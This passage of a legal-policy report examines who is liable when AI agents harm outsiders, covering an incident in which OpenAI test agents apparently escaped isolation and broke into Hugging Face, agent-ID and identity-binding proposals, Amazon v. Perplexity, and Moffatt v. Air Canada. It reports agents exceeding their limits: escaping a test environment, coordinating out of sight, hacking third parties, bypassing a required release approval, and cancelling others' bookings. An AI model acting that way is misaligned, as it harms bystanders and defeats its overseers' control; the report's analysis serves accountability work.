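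But the agents are not employees. In law an "agent" is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement* of agency law, a summary that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The UK taskforce reached a similar result for England. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's IMDA, records that a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials briefly considered using agency rules to attribute an AI agent's acts to the company that authorised them, then set the idea aside in favour of contract and negligence.

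If the agents are instruments, a court has to ask what OpenAI's human staff knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference could decide a case under the computer crime statute, because ignoring a sign comes close to knowledge, while missing one is only carelessness. Staff did learn in June that agents were using an improvised message board, but that alone doesn't show they knew the agents would attack Hugging Face.

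LASST relies on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. The section stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant must still prove every part of the claim, including knowledge. The section also allows defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability.

Federal law is even less promising. The main federal hacking statute requires intent and excludes claims for negligent software design. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Bloomberg, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

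### Negligence and what OpenAI could foresee

Negligence does not require proof of knowledge, since carelessness is enough. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that was not too remote. Foreseeability affects both duty and remoteness.

IMDA distinguishes between whether a defendant could have foreseen a risk of harm, the type of harm, and how the harm would come about. Normally only the first two matter. Suppose a company's trading agent starts stealing from other users' accounts. Even if the company never imagined theft, it could foresee that the agent might lose people money, and that may be enough to make it liable.

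Much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. A judge who follows the usual rule should describe it broadly, as unauthorised access to an outsider's computers, because the coordination between agents only concerns how the harm came about. That kind of access is an obvious risk of testing how well AI models hack. OpenAI would describe the harm narrowly, as a coordinated attack by 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated, an event that sounds far-fetched.

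OpenAI's conduct before the attack also counts against it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the agents' message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. According to LASST, OpenAI took the affected internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, two days before the first attacks in Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

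OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges in a heading that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be the most useful sentence a claimant has. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure how well a model hacks while a filter is stopping it. This is a fair reason not to let the filter block the model, but OpenAI could still have run it as an alarm.

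In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says claimants would probably have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. He thinks this is harder to meet than strict liability, particularly while the industry has few settled safety norms. Anat Lior of Drexel University is more optimistic. She argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the software. The same inference seems reasonable when a company's test agents enter an unrelated party's servers.

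Hugging Face has an unusually strong case because OpenAI both developed and operated the agents, so nobody else shares the blame for letting them out. Axios describes a smaller incident in Australia in which the developer and operator were separate. A man asked his agent to get him a place in a fully booked fitness class, and it allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. He had not asked it to break in, and the developer had built a general assistant. The displaced customer would have to prove whether the user or the developer was careless, and she could recover at most roughly the price of a class. Many members of IMDA's group thought such proof would be difficult and costly to get, and some thought it might be impossible. Others replied that courts already divide blame among several careless parties and can adapt.

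### Losses that are only money

Courts in many countries reject negligence claims for pure economic loss unless the two sides had a special relationship, because one accident can cost an almost unlimited number of strangers money. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak. The businesses had lost customers when residents moved out, but the leak had not injured the plaintiffs or damaged their property.

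Most of what Hugging Face spent on the incident probably went to staff time, new credentials and outside help, and OpenAI would call all of that purely economic loss. Hugging Face could answer that the agents damaged its property by altering its systems, but courts disagree about whether data and software count as property. This dispute doesn't arise under the computer crime statute, which expressly lets the owner recover investigation costs.

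People harmed less directly by the break-in have no such statute to rely on. A programmer who missed a deadline because RubyGems had closed registrations in May owned none of the affected computers. Her position is much like that of the shops near the gas leak, however careless OpenAI was. Singapore's courts are slightly more open to such claims because they apply the same duty-of-care test to every type of loss, but she would still need to show a close enough connection to OpenAI.

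### Product defects and things that escape

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, and American courts let bystanders use it. But it covers products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was still testing these models. Someone harmed by a released agent would have a better argument, but American courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. Product liability also generally excludes pure economic loss. IMDA notes that Singapore's product rules do not cover losses from AI, while the European Union has just widened its own.

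Some members of the Singapore group preferred an analogy with *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case. Water from a reservoir had burst into a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of carelessness because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped. Agents that get out of a test environment fit this analogy surprisingly well. Other members were wary of calling AI agents dangerous things. Calo doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see the technology as socially useful.

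### Harm that nobody could foresee

Most of the Singapore group thought existing law could handle many cases, with some adaptation. They found it harder to say who should pay when everyone took sensible precautions and the agent still did something unexpected. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval.

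If an agent causes a type of harm that no one could have foreseen, nobody may be liable in negligence, and the victim bears the loss. Some members of the group answered that everybody knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or runs one has foreseen and accepted that risk. This argument is persuasive against a developer that chose how much freedom to give its agent, but it is harsh on an ordinary user who cannot judge what the agent might do. The group did not settle the matter, but suggested weighing how transparent each party had been, whether those who benefit from agents also carry the risk, and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent.

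IMDA published the paper in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers can no longer plausibly argue that an agent breaking into a stranger's computers is unforeseeable. Publicity about one incident makes later victims' claims easier to make, even if the first victim recovers nothing.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This works only if victims are willing to sue and the law lets them win. Hugging Face has not sued, and the lawsuits others have filed cannot win it any money. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm, warning that it would not tolerate late notice. If firms obey, future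 victims should be notified sooner than Australia was, but the warning does not give them a claim for compensation.

Members of Congress have proposed several changes to the liability rules. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is close to negligence, but the bill specifies the duty. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

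The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has the clause that best fits Hugging Face's situation. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A claimant would not need to have bought or used the model, and what the developer's staff knew would matter less. The clause would be less useful against an anonymous operator like the one in Shambaugh's case, because it is aimed at developers. A developer could also argue that an agent following a combative personality file was doing what its operator intended. The final wording would determine whether the clause covered purely economic losses. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

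## Agent identification: tracing an action to a responsible person

Most bystanders would be in Shambaugh's position, with no way to find out who ran the agent that harmed them. An agent ID, which is an identifier attached to a running agent, is meant to help them by linking the agent's actions to information about it, including who is responsible for it. Car number plates work in much the same way. A witness can write one down without knowing the driver, and the licensing authority can look up the owner.

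### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two people using the same product have separate instances, and one may be malfunctioning or hijacked while the other works normally. A victim could not tell from the product's name which instance did the damage. A user account can cover many sessions, so it is not precise enough either. An API token, the key a program uses to access an online service, does not identify the agent on other services.

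Each ID contains an identifier and some attributes. The identifier is a unique string, in the simplest version a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are the information the ID holds or links to. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They leave out the user's name, which they think may belong in an ID only when the stakes are high, as when an agent deals with critical infrastructure. Even then, they think perhaps only government authorities should see it.

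The company that hosts the agent for its users, which the proposal calls the deployer, would issue the IDs. It could generate an ID whenever a user opens a new session and attach it to every request the agent makes to an outside service. If it also recorded which account each ID belonged to, it could later trace an action to a customer.

The recipient of an agent's ID needs a reason to trust it, because an attacker might alter an ID in transit, make one up, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents the alteration. A digital signature exposes made-up IDs, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. To stop people from reusing genuine IDs, the hosting company has to bind each ID to the agent's particular outputs. Even then, the information in the ID may be wrong or out of date.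 As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its published documentation for the model.

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they want agents without IDs to keep some access to services. They also claim only modest benefits. In one of their examples, a user directs an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several hosting companies to do the calling. IDs would let the police trace the sub-agents back to the first agent and its user. The police could probably do this anyway by asking internet providers to trace the connections, so IDs might only save them time. But for a bystander with a small loss, saving time could determine whether a claim is worth making.

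### Linking the ID to a name

A victim cannot tell whom to hold responsible from an ID that leads only to a hosting company. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds identity binding, which means checking a legal person's identity and linking it to an agent or its actions so that the person can answer for them. An agent may need to be linked to several parties, such as the employee who gives it a task, the manager who reviews its work and the insurer that covers its mistakes.

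An agent can be bound to a person without publishing that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it when someone has good reason to ask, as internet providers give subscribers' details to criminal investigators. Or it might confirm only that a real person is responsible. The 2025 paper leaves open who may ask for a name and on what conditions. Those conditions matter more to a harmed outsider than the technology does, because an intermediary that gives names only to the police is no help with a small private claim.

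The paper discusses several other kinds of infrastructure alongside IDs. One is certification, in which an auditor, hosting company or user makes checkable claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely a human supervises it. After an incident, an auditor might certify that an attacker had hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, which could support a request to undo what it did. But certificates are unreliable if their issuers don't check the claims. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, sold privacy seals to websites and often failed to check the sites. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without one.

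Incident reporting systems would collect reports from people and from other agents. These reports matter because a hosting company may not see what its agent did to someone else's systems, and an agent that runs on a private computer may have no one monitoring it. Some civil society groups already accept reports about AI, but no government or industry body has committed itself to responding to them, so sending a report is not much like making a claim. Chan and colleagues also worry that agents will flood these systems with convincing false reports. Requiring proof of identity would help, but it would make reporting harder for victims who want to stay anonymous.

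Finally, rollbacks are tools for voiding or undoing what an agent did. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take posts down. Merchants may resist anything that makes sales less certain, and users who can easily reverse a mistake have less reason to supervise their agents. The paper suggests offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost. This is reasonable for a user who regrets a purchase, but a third party never had the chance to buy the insurance, so the operator would have to pay for it on their behalf.

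### One cancelled booking

Suppose a man tells his agent to find him a tennis court for Saturday, and the agent cancels a stranger's booking to free one up. Suppose also that everyone involved has adopted the whole scheme, with a registry as the trusted intermediary.

1. **Registration.** The man signs up with a hosting company, which checks his identity and passes his name to the registry. When he starts the agent, the company issues an ID for that session and the registry links it to him.
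2. **Signed request.** The agent asks the booking site to cancel the stranger's slot. The request carries the ID and the hosting company's signature, which the site checks against the company's public key.
3. **Log entry.** The site stores the request, the time and the ID. The hosting company separately stores the man's instructions and the steps the agent took.
4. **Complaint.** The stranger arrives on Saturday, finds someone else on her court and complains to the site. Its staff look up the cancellation and find the ID.
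5. **Disclosure.** She or the site sends the ID to the registry with evidence of the cancellation. The registry checks that the ID was in use at the time and that the complaint meets its conditions for disclosure.
6. **A named person.** The registry gives her the man's name, or forwards her claim to him without revealing it.

| Record | Who holds it | What the displaced player can see |
|---|---|---|
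| The man's name and proof of identity | Registry, hosting company | Nothing, unless the registry's rules or a court allow it |
| The cancellation request and its ID | Booking site | Whatever the site agrees to show her |
| The agent's documentation and past incidents | Linked from the ID | Probably all of it, once she has the ID |
| The man's instructions and the agent's steps | Hosting company | Nothing, unless a court orders disclosure |

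This is a big improvement on the chain of subpoenas that Shambaugh would have needed. Here one request to one body could be enough.

Still, the player depends on the booking site at the fourth step. Unlike a number plate, which any passer-by can read, an agent's ID is visible only to the computer that receives its request. The 2024 proposal distinguishes parties who receive an ID by dealing with the agent from others, such as auditors and regulators, who get it from those parties or from records. Most bystanders are in the second group. If the site's staff assume that the player cancelled the booking herself, or don't check their log, the ID goes unused.

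Even with the man's name, she doesn't know whether he told the agent to cancel other people's bookings or the agent did so without being told to. The hosting company's records would show which, but neither proposal gives her a right to see them. She also needs somewhere to take a dispute over a sum as small as the price of an hour's tennis.

### Copies, sub-agents and two kinds of identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder case than the tennis example, which involves only one agent. In 2030, a householder accepts an offer from Claude to speed up the home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on a GPT model, and sends out cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents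 no longer exist. The logs show that something calling itself a Claude agent approved the connection, and nobody admits to running it.

One argument is that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts the AIs into lasting units, each with its own consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one.

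The case for thick identity starts from the limits of human responsibility. Even a user who chooses and instructs an agent carefully may be unable to predict everything it will do, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Employers are in a similar position. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would be unable to punish the person best able to prevent the killing. Arbel and colleagues think that agents pursue goals and respond to incentives, so a penalty that interferes with an agent's goals should change its behaviour. But the penalty has to fall on the right agent. They give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never change Betty's behaviour.

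It's hard to tell where one agent ends and another begins. Seventeen copies of an agent might count as one agent or seventeen. A copy might include only the underlying model, or also its instructions and the conversation so far. Models from different companies can work together closely enough to look like a single actor, and one agent can have its model, instructions and memory replaced bit by bit. Some agents exist only for the length of a task. Outsiders can observe only what agents do, and two agents may behave alike for different reasons.

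Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, so that the law would not have to count agents. AIs would run it, and people whose names are on record would own it. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued. An AI could act for it only by presenting a digital certificate, which the AI managers could share with subordinates in limited form. Because the A-corp could lose its assets if the managers granted power carelessly, they would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that did this badly would eventually run out of money. Arbel and colleagues argue that each surviving A-corp would in time behave like one agent, and the law could treat it as one.

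Thin identity gives someone seeking redress most of what they need. It also works fairly well when an agent has been copied. If every copy inherits the link to the same householder, the victim can find a name without knowing which of the seventeen acted, although which copy acted may matter later for proving fault. Tracing becomes harder when an agent hires help from a service that belongs to somebody else, as in the story. The links between parent and child agents in Chan and colleagues' proposal address this, but a user can break the chain by copying the text of one session into another. Users can also combine several hosted models in their own software, where no hosting company would notice the new agent.

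An A-corp would give the victim a defendant with its own assets, which helps only if it has enough of them. Its owners would be liable only where they could reasonably have prevented the harm, so in other cases a victim might win and collect nothing. The certificate also suits contracts better than break-ins, because an act without a certificate would not count as the A-corp's act, and an agent breaking into a server has no reason to present one.

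Penalties may also fail to deter agents. In a simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models change their behaviour as legal payoffs change, but choosing between stated payoffs is easier than weighing the risk of a lawsuit in the middle of a long task. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack described their conduct as unethical and carried on. They faced no penalty, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that recognising a rule may not be enough to make an agent follow it.

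### Signatures and tokens already in use

Companies have partly built a limited form of agent identification, mostly to help websites and shops decide which agents to let in. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, allows a program to sign the requests it sends to a website. Since 2025, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has been drafting rules for bots and agents to identify themselves this way. The company behind an agent publishes its public key at its own web address, and the website uses the key to check the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. A valid signature shows which company's product is visiting but not which customer sent it.

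The card networks go further because they need to know who is paying. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature to show a merchant that Visa has approved the agent and whether the agent is browsing or buying. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token that works only for a registered agent and within limits the cardholder has agreed to. The cardholder's bank already knows the cardholder, so for purchases these systems come close to identity binding. Their records may also matter in a card dispute.

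Other systems deal with permission. OAuth, the method behind "sign in with Google" buttons, lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Authenticated delegation applies the same idea to agents, using a signed token that records whom the agent acts for, what it may do and when the permission ends. An agent that delegates work to a sub-agent can give it a token with narrower permissions. Inside companies, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets an organisation register and control its agents, and the open standard SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can check.

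| System | What it establishes | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | Which company's agent sent the request | The website that received it |
| Visa's protocol | That Visa has approved the agent | The merchant |
| Mastercard's tokens | Which registered agent is paying, and its limits | The card network and the cardholder's bank |
| Delegation tokens | Whom the agent acts for and what it may do | The service the agent uses |
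| Entra Agent ID, SPIFFE | Which agent or program is running, and what it may reach | The organisation running it |

A harmed third party cannot query any of these systems. Anyone can look up a company's public key, but the key is useless without the signed request, which only the website has. A merchant can tell whether an approved agent placed an order, and a bank can tell whose card paid, but a person whose name the agent misused to place the order has to ask one of them for help.

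*Law at the Speed of AI* objects that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission had the right to. It proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons, and argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, want services to stay open to agents without IDs.

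American standards work is narrower for now. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops technical standards, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents, mainly those that organisations run on their own systems. This work should improve the logs that a future complaint would rely on, but it doesn't include a service that lets outsiders ask who is responsible for an agent.

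### Whether a website may insist on knowing

Nearly all of this depends on agents identifying themselves, and a lawsuit by Amazon showed that American hacking law does little to make them do so. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. According to the law firm Shumaker, Perplexity decided not to send a "user-agent string", a short label that browsers attach to their requests, which would have let Amazon detect and block the agent.

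Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the injunction would have kept the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser out of Amazon's store, but later stays prevented it from taking effect. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw the injunction out. The court rejected another attempt by Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court.

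The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court based its answer on how Comet works. Comet runs on the shopper's machine. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the shopper accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime statute failed for the same reason.

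The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals, and thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". They kept the ruling narrow, stating that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, accepts that Amazon may have other viable claims.

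In a footnote, the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so it didn't decide that agents may hide what they are. Amazon could require customers to use only agents that identify themselves, and it could close the accounts of those who refuse or sue them for breach of contract. But it apparently can't use hacking law against a developer whose agent runs on the customer's machine. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that if many sites set such conditions, people could break them by accident during ordinary browsing. Yet Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear, and he sees no easy way to reconcile the two concerns.

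The ruling also implies that an ID has to lead to the user as well as the company. If the shopper is the one who accesses the store, a signature that names only Perplexity leads to the wrong party, at least for a claim under this statute. Finding out what the user asked for will still be awkward because the records may be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence.

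The same reasoning protects a company less when it runs its own agents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack, because there is no separate user between the company and the victim's computers.

### What IDs would have changed in past incidents

In Shambaugh's case the main difficulty is that no hosting company ran the agent. Each provider whose model it used could have issued an ID for its own sessions, but the agent software, not the provider, sent the posts to GitHub. The operator could therefore have left the IDs off unless GitHub required one. GitHub's terms already make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for its actions, but they require only a valid email address.

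If GitHub had required an ID linked to a verified name, Shambaugh could have contacted the registry on the first day. It is less clear that the registry should have named the operator. A court might well have refused to, and if a registry disclosed names more readily than courts, people could use it to get around the protection for anonymous speech. Asking the registry to forward a message is much easier to justify. The operator switched the agent off after Shambaugh's public appeal, and a private message through the registry might have achieved that sooner.

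IDs would probably have helped less at Hugging Face. A hosting company attaches IDs to requests that it expects its agents to send, and OpenAI did not expect its test agents to go where they did. An agent breaking in would have little reason to identify itself, and Hugging Face could not refuse all unsigned requests, because human visitors don't sign theirs. OpenAI could have signed all traffic leaving its test systems, whatever the agents intended, unless the agents had found a way out that bypassed the signing.

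An agent ID makes tracing quicker once someone notices the harm, but it doesn't alert anyone to it. In the Medicare case, a signed request in the portal's logs would have shown whose agent it was, but nobody asked for about three months. To find out sooner, the portal's staff would have needed software that raised an alarm when an agent reached pages closed to the public, or a prompt report from OpenAI.

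### Privacy, evasion and small developers

The most serious objection to tracing agents is that it also makes people traceable. Someone may use an agent to look into an illness, contact a journalist or organise a protest. Even an ID with no name in it can reveal who that person is if several services compare what the same ID did, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. Attackers could also use IDs to find wealthy users' agents and feed those agents hidden instructions. Chan and colleagues, who raise these risks themselves, also warn that governments could force hosting companies to reveal users, and that companies might start ranking users and unfairly shut some out.

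The usual reply to privacy concerns is to split the information. Services would hold agents' IDs without names, and the registry would hold names without records of what each agent had done. This protects against a curious company or a single data leak, but not against a government that can compel both to disclose what they hold. Legal limits on disclosure offer little protection where the government ignores them. Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding may not suit every use of agents. It would be sensible to require it for moving money or changing other people's records, but not for reading public pages. Publishing is a harder case, since the agent that attacked Shambaugh did its harm by posting opinions under a pseudonym, which people have a right to do.

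IDs can also point to the wrong person. A thief might use a stolen ID to send spam or attack a website, and the ID's owner might lack the money or expertise to show that the record was misleading. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should not be the only or conclusive evidence in an investigation. People can also lend their IDs to others.

People who intend harm will not register their agents, and they can run an openly available model on their own computer, with no hosting company to issue an ID or keep a log. Arbel and colleagues expect even well-meaning users to prefer agents that are hard to trace, because any user risks liability. Both of Chan's papers propose pressure from the services that agents need. A bank could refuse large payments from agents without IDs, and a telephone company could require an ID before it connects an agent's calls. Websites could slow down unidentified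 visitors that fail a test for being human, although agents keep getting better at passing such tests. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, spread in a similar way when browsers began warning people about sites that lacked it.

This pressure works where an intermediary already has a reason to check, as banks do. It is much weaker against an agent that only needs to publish a web page, since some host will accept it. A careful operator with a malicious purpose will probably stay anonymous. Registration would catch more of the careless operators, who have no plan to hide and may cause a large share of everyday harm.

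Pressure from services can hurt small developers and hobbyists. If large platforms accept only agents from companies they recognise, people who run their own agents must move to one of those companies or lose access. Incumbents can also spread their own standards through existing partners, so a newcomer's better system may never catch on. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites automatically, so that people who run their own agents could get IDs easily.

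Let's Encrypt is a good comparison for issuing IDs but not for linking them to named people. It checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. Identity binding requires somebody to inspect documents, store them securely and handle disclosure requests, all of which costs money. Fees that rise with the number of agents an operator runs could cover this, so that a hobbyist with one agent pays almost nothing. A registry would also need to accept applicants without a company, or it couldn't trace the people most likely to run agents outside the big platforms.

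## Undoing a contract made by a machine: Moffatt v. Air Canada and the right to correct errors

Unlike the tennis player who lost her court, Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada passenger, had somewhere to take a dispute over a small sum. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims mostly online, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02 because its chatbot had given a wrong answer about refunds. The tribunal issued the decision in February 2024. The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an AI agent. But agents also make statements and promises to strangers, and someone has to be responsible for those too.

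### The wrong answer about bereavement fares

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests made after travel.

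Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 and later one back for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline until February. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had also supplied the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline is responsible for everything on its website.

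Moffatt still had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation. The first was a duty of care, which Rivers found Air Canada owed Moffatt as a customer. The second was an untrue or misleading statement, and the airline's policy page showed that the chatbot's answer was one. The third was carelessness, and Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The fourth was reasonable reliance, and nothing on the site marked the chatbot as less trustworthy than the policy page. The fifth was a loss caused by that reliance, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have paid full fare to fly at short notice.

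The finding of carelessness is the most useful part of the decision for other claimants because Rivers made it without evidence from either side about how the chatbot worked. As a customer, Moffatt also avoided the rule against recovering pure economic loss, which would stop many bystanders.

### What made the claim affordable

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 for its fees. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. Air Canada produced no evidence of a different fare, so Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline. To calculate the damages, he added taxes and charges to the $380 and subtracted the total from what Moffatt had paid. He made two addition errors that each reduced the damages by $10, so his figures should have given $670.88.

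Moffatt had no lawyer, and a lawyer would probably have cost more than the claim was worth. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and the main exhibit was a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada, represented by an employee, relied on terms in its tariff (the airline's conditions of carriage) but did not produce them, so that defence failed. Moffatt could file the order with the Provincial Court and enforce it like any court order.

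The decision still came 15 months after the first refund request, and it does not bind other courts. An airline that submitted its contract terms as evidence might do better. Moffatt also kept the flights and recovered only the overpayment, whereas someone who never wanted the purchase needs to undo the contract.

### Whose contract it is

American law settled who is bound by a machine's contract long before AI agents could make purchases. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), with minor variations. The exception is New York, whose own statute doesn't mention software that makes contracts. The federal E-SIGN Act does, and it recognises such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable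 to the person they would bind.

The uniform act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no human knew about it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent, such as a computer that sends out a purchase order when stock runs low. The drafters reasoned that a tool has no will, so whoever uses it is responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

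If an AI agent is treated as a tool, its user cannot escape a contract by arguing that the agent had no authority to spend so much, because the concept of authority doesn't apply to tools. The result is usually the same with a human assistant, since private instructions to an assistant don't normally affect a seller who had no way of knowing about them. But a human assistant who disobeys may have to compensate the employer, whereas the user of an AI agent has to seek compensation from its developer. Proskauer notes that the terms of early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims against the developer.

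### The right to correct an error

Section 10 of the act lets some people cancel a mistaken order. For example, a man at home who types 100 instead of 10 into a coffee roaster's website, which accepts orders automatically, can cancel if he meets every condition.

He must be an individual who made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as the roaster's ordering system. An error made by the system does not count, and the drafters leave it to other rules.

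He has this right only if the website gave him no chance to prevent or correct the error. If it showed a confirmation screen listing 100 bags and he clicked through, he loses the right. The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add such screens.

Once he learns of the error, he must promptly tell the roaster about it and say that he did not intend to be bound by the order. How quickly he must do this depends on the circumstances, including how easy the roaster is to reach.

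He must take reasonable steps to send the coffee back, or destroy it if the roaster prefers, and follow any reasonable instructions.

He must not have used the coffee or gained anything from it. If he had bought a market report instead, even having access to the information would count as a benefit. The drafters also ruled out cancellation if the goods change in value before he can return them, which would exclude most share purchases.

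The roaster's terms and conditions cannot remove this right. But someone shopping through an agent fails the first condition, because the agent places the order and usually makes the error too.

### Two models that cover the agent's own errors

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, finished its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 7, an automated system's action is attributed according to whatever procedure the parties agreed on or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result is not a reason to deny attribution.

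Article 8 softens this. A party cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The article covers programming faults and outside interference as well as an AI system's unpredictable behaviour. It is optional because some of the countries involved thought existing contract law was enough.

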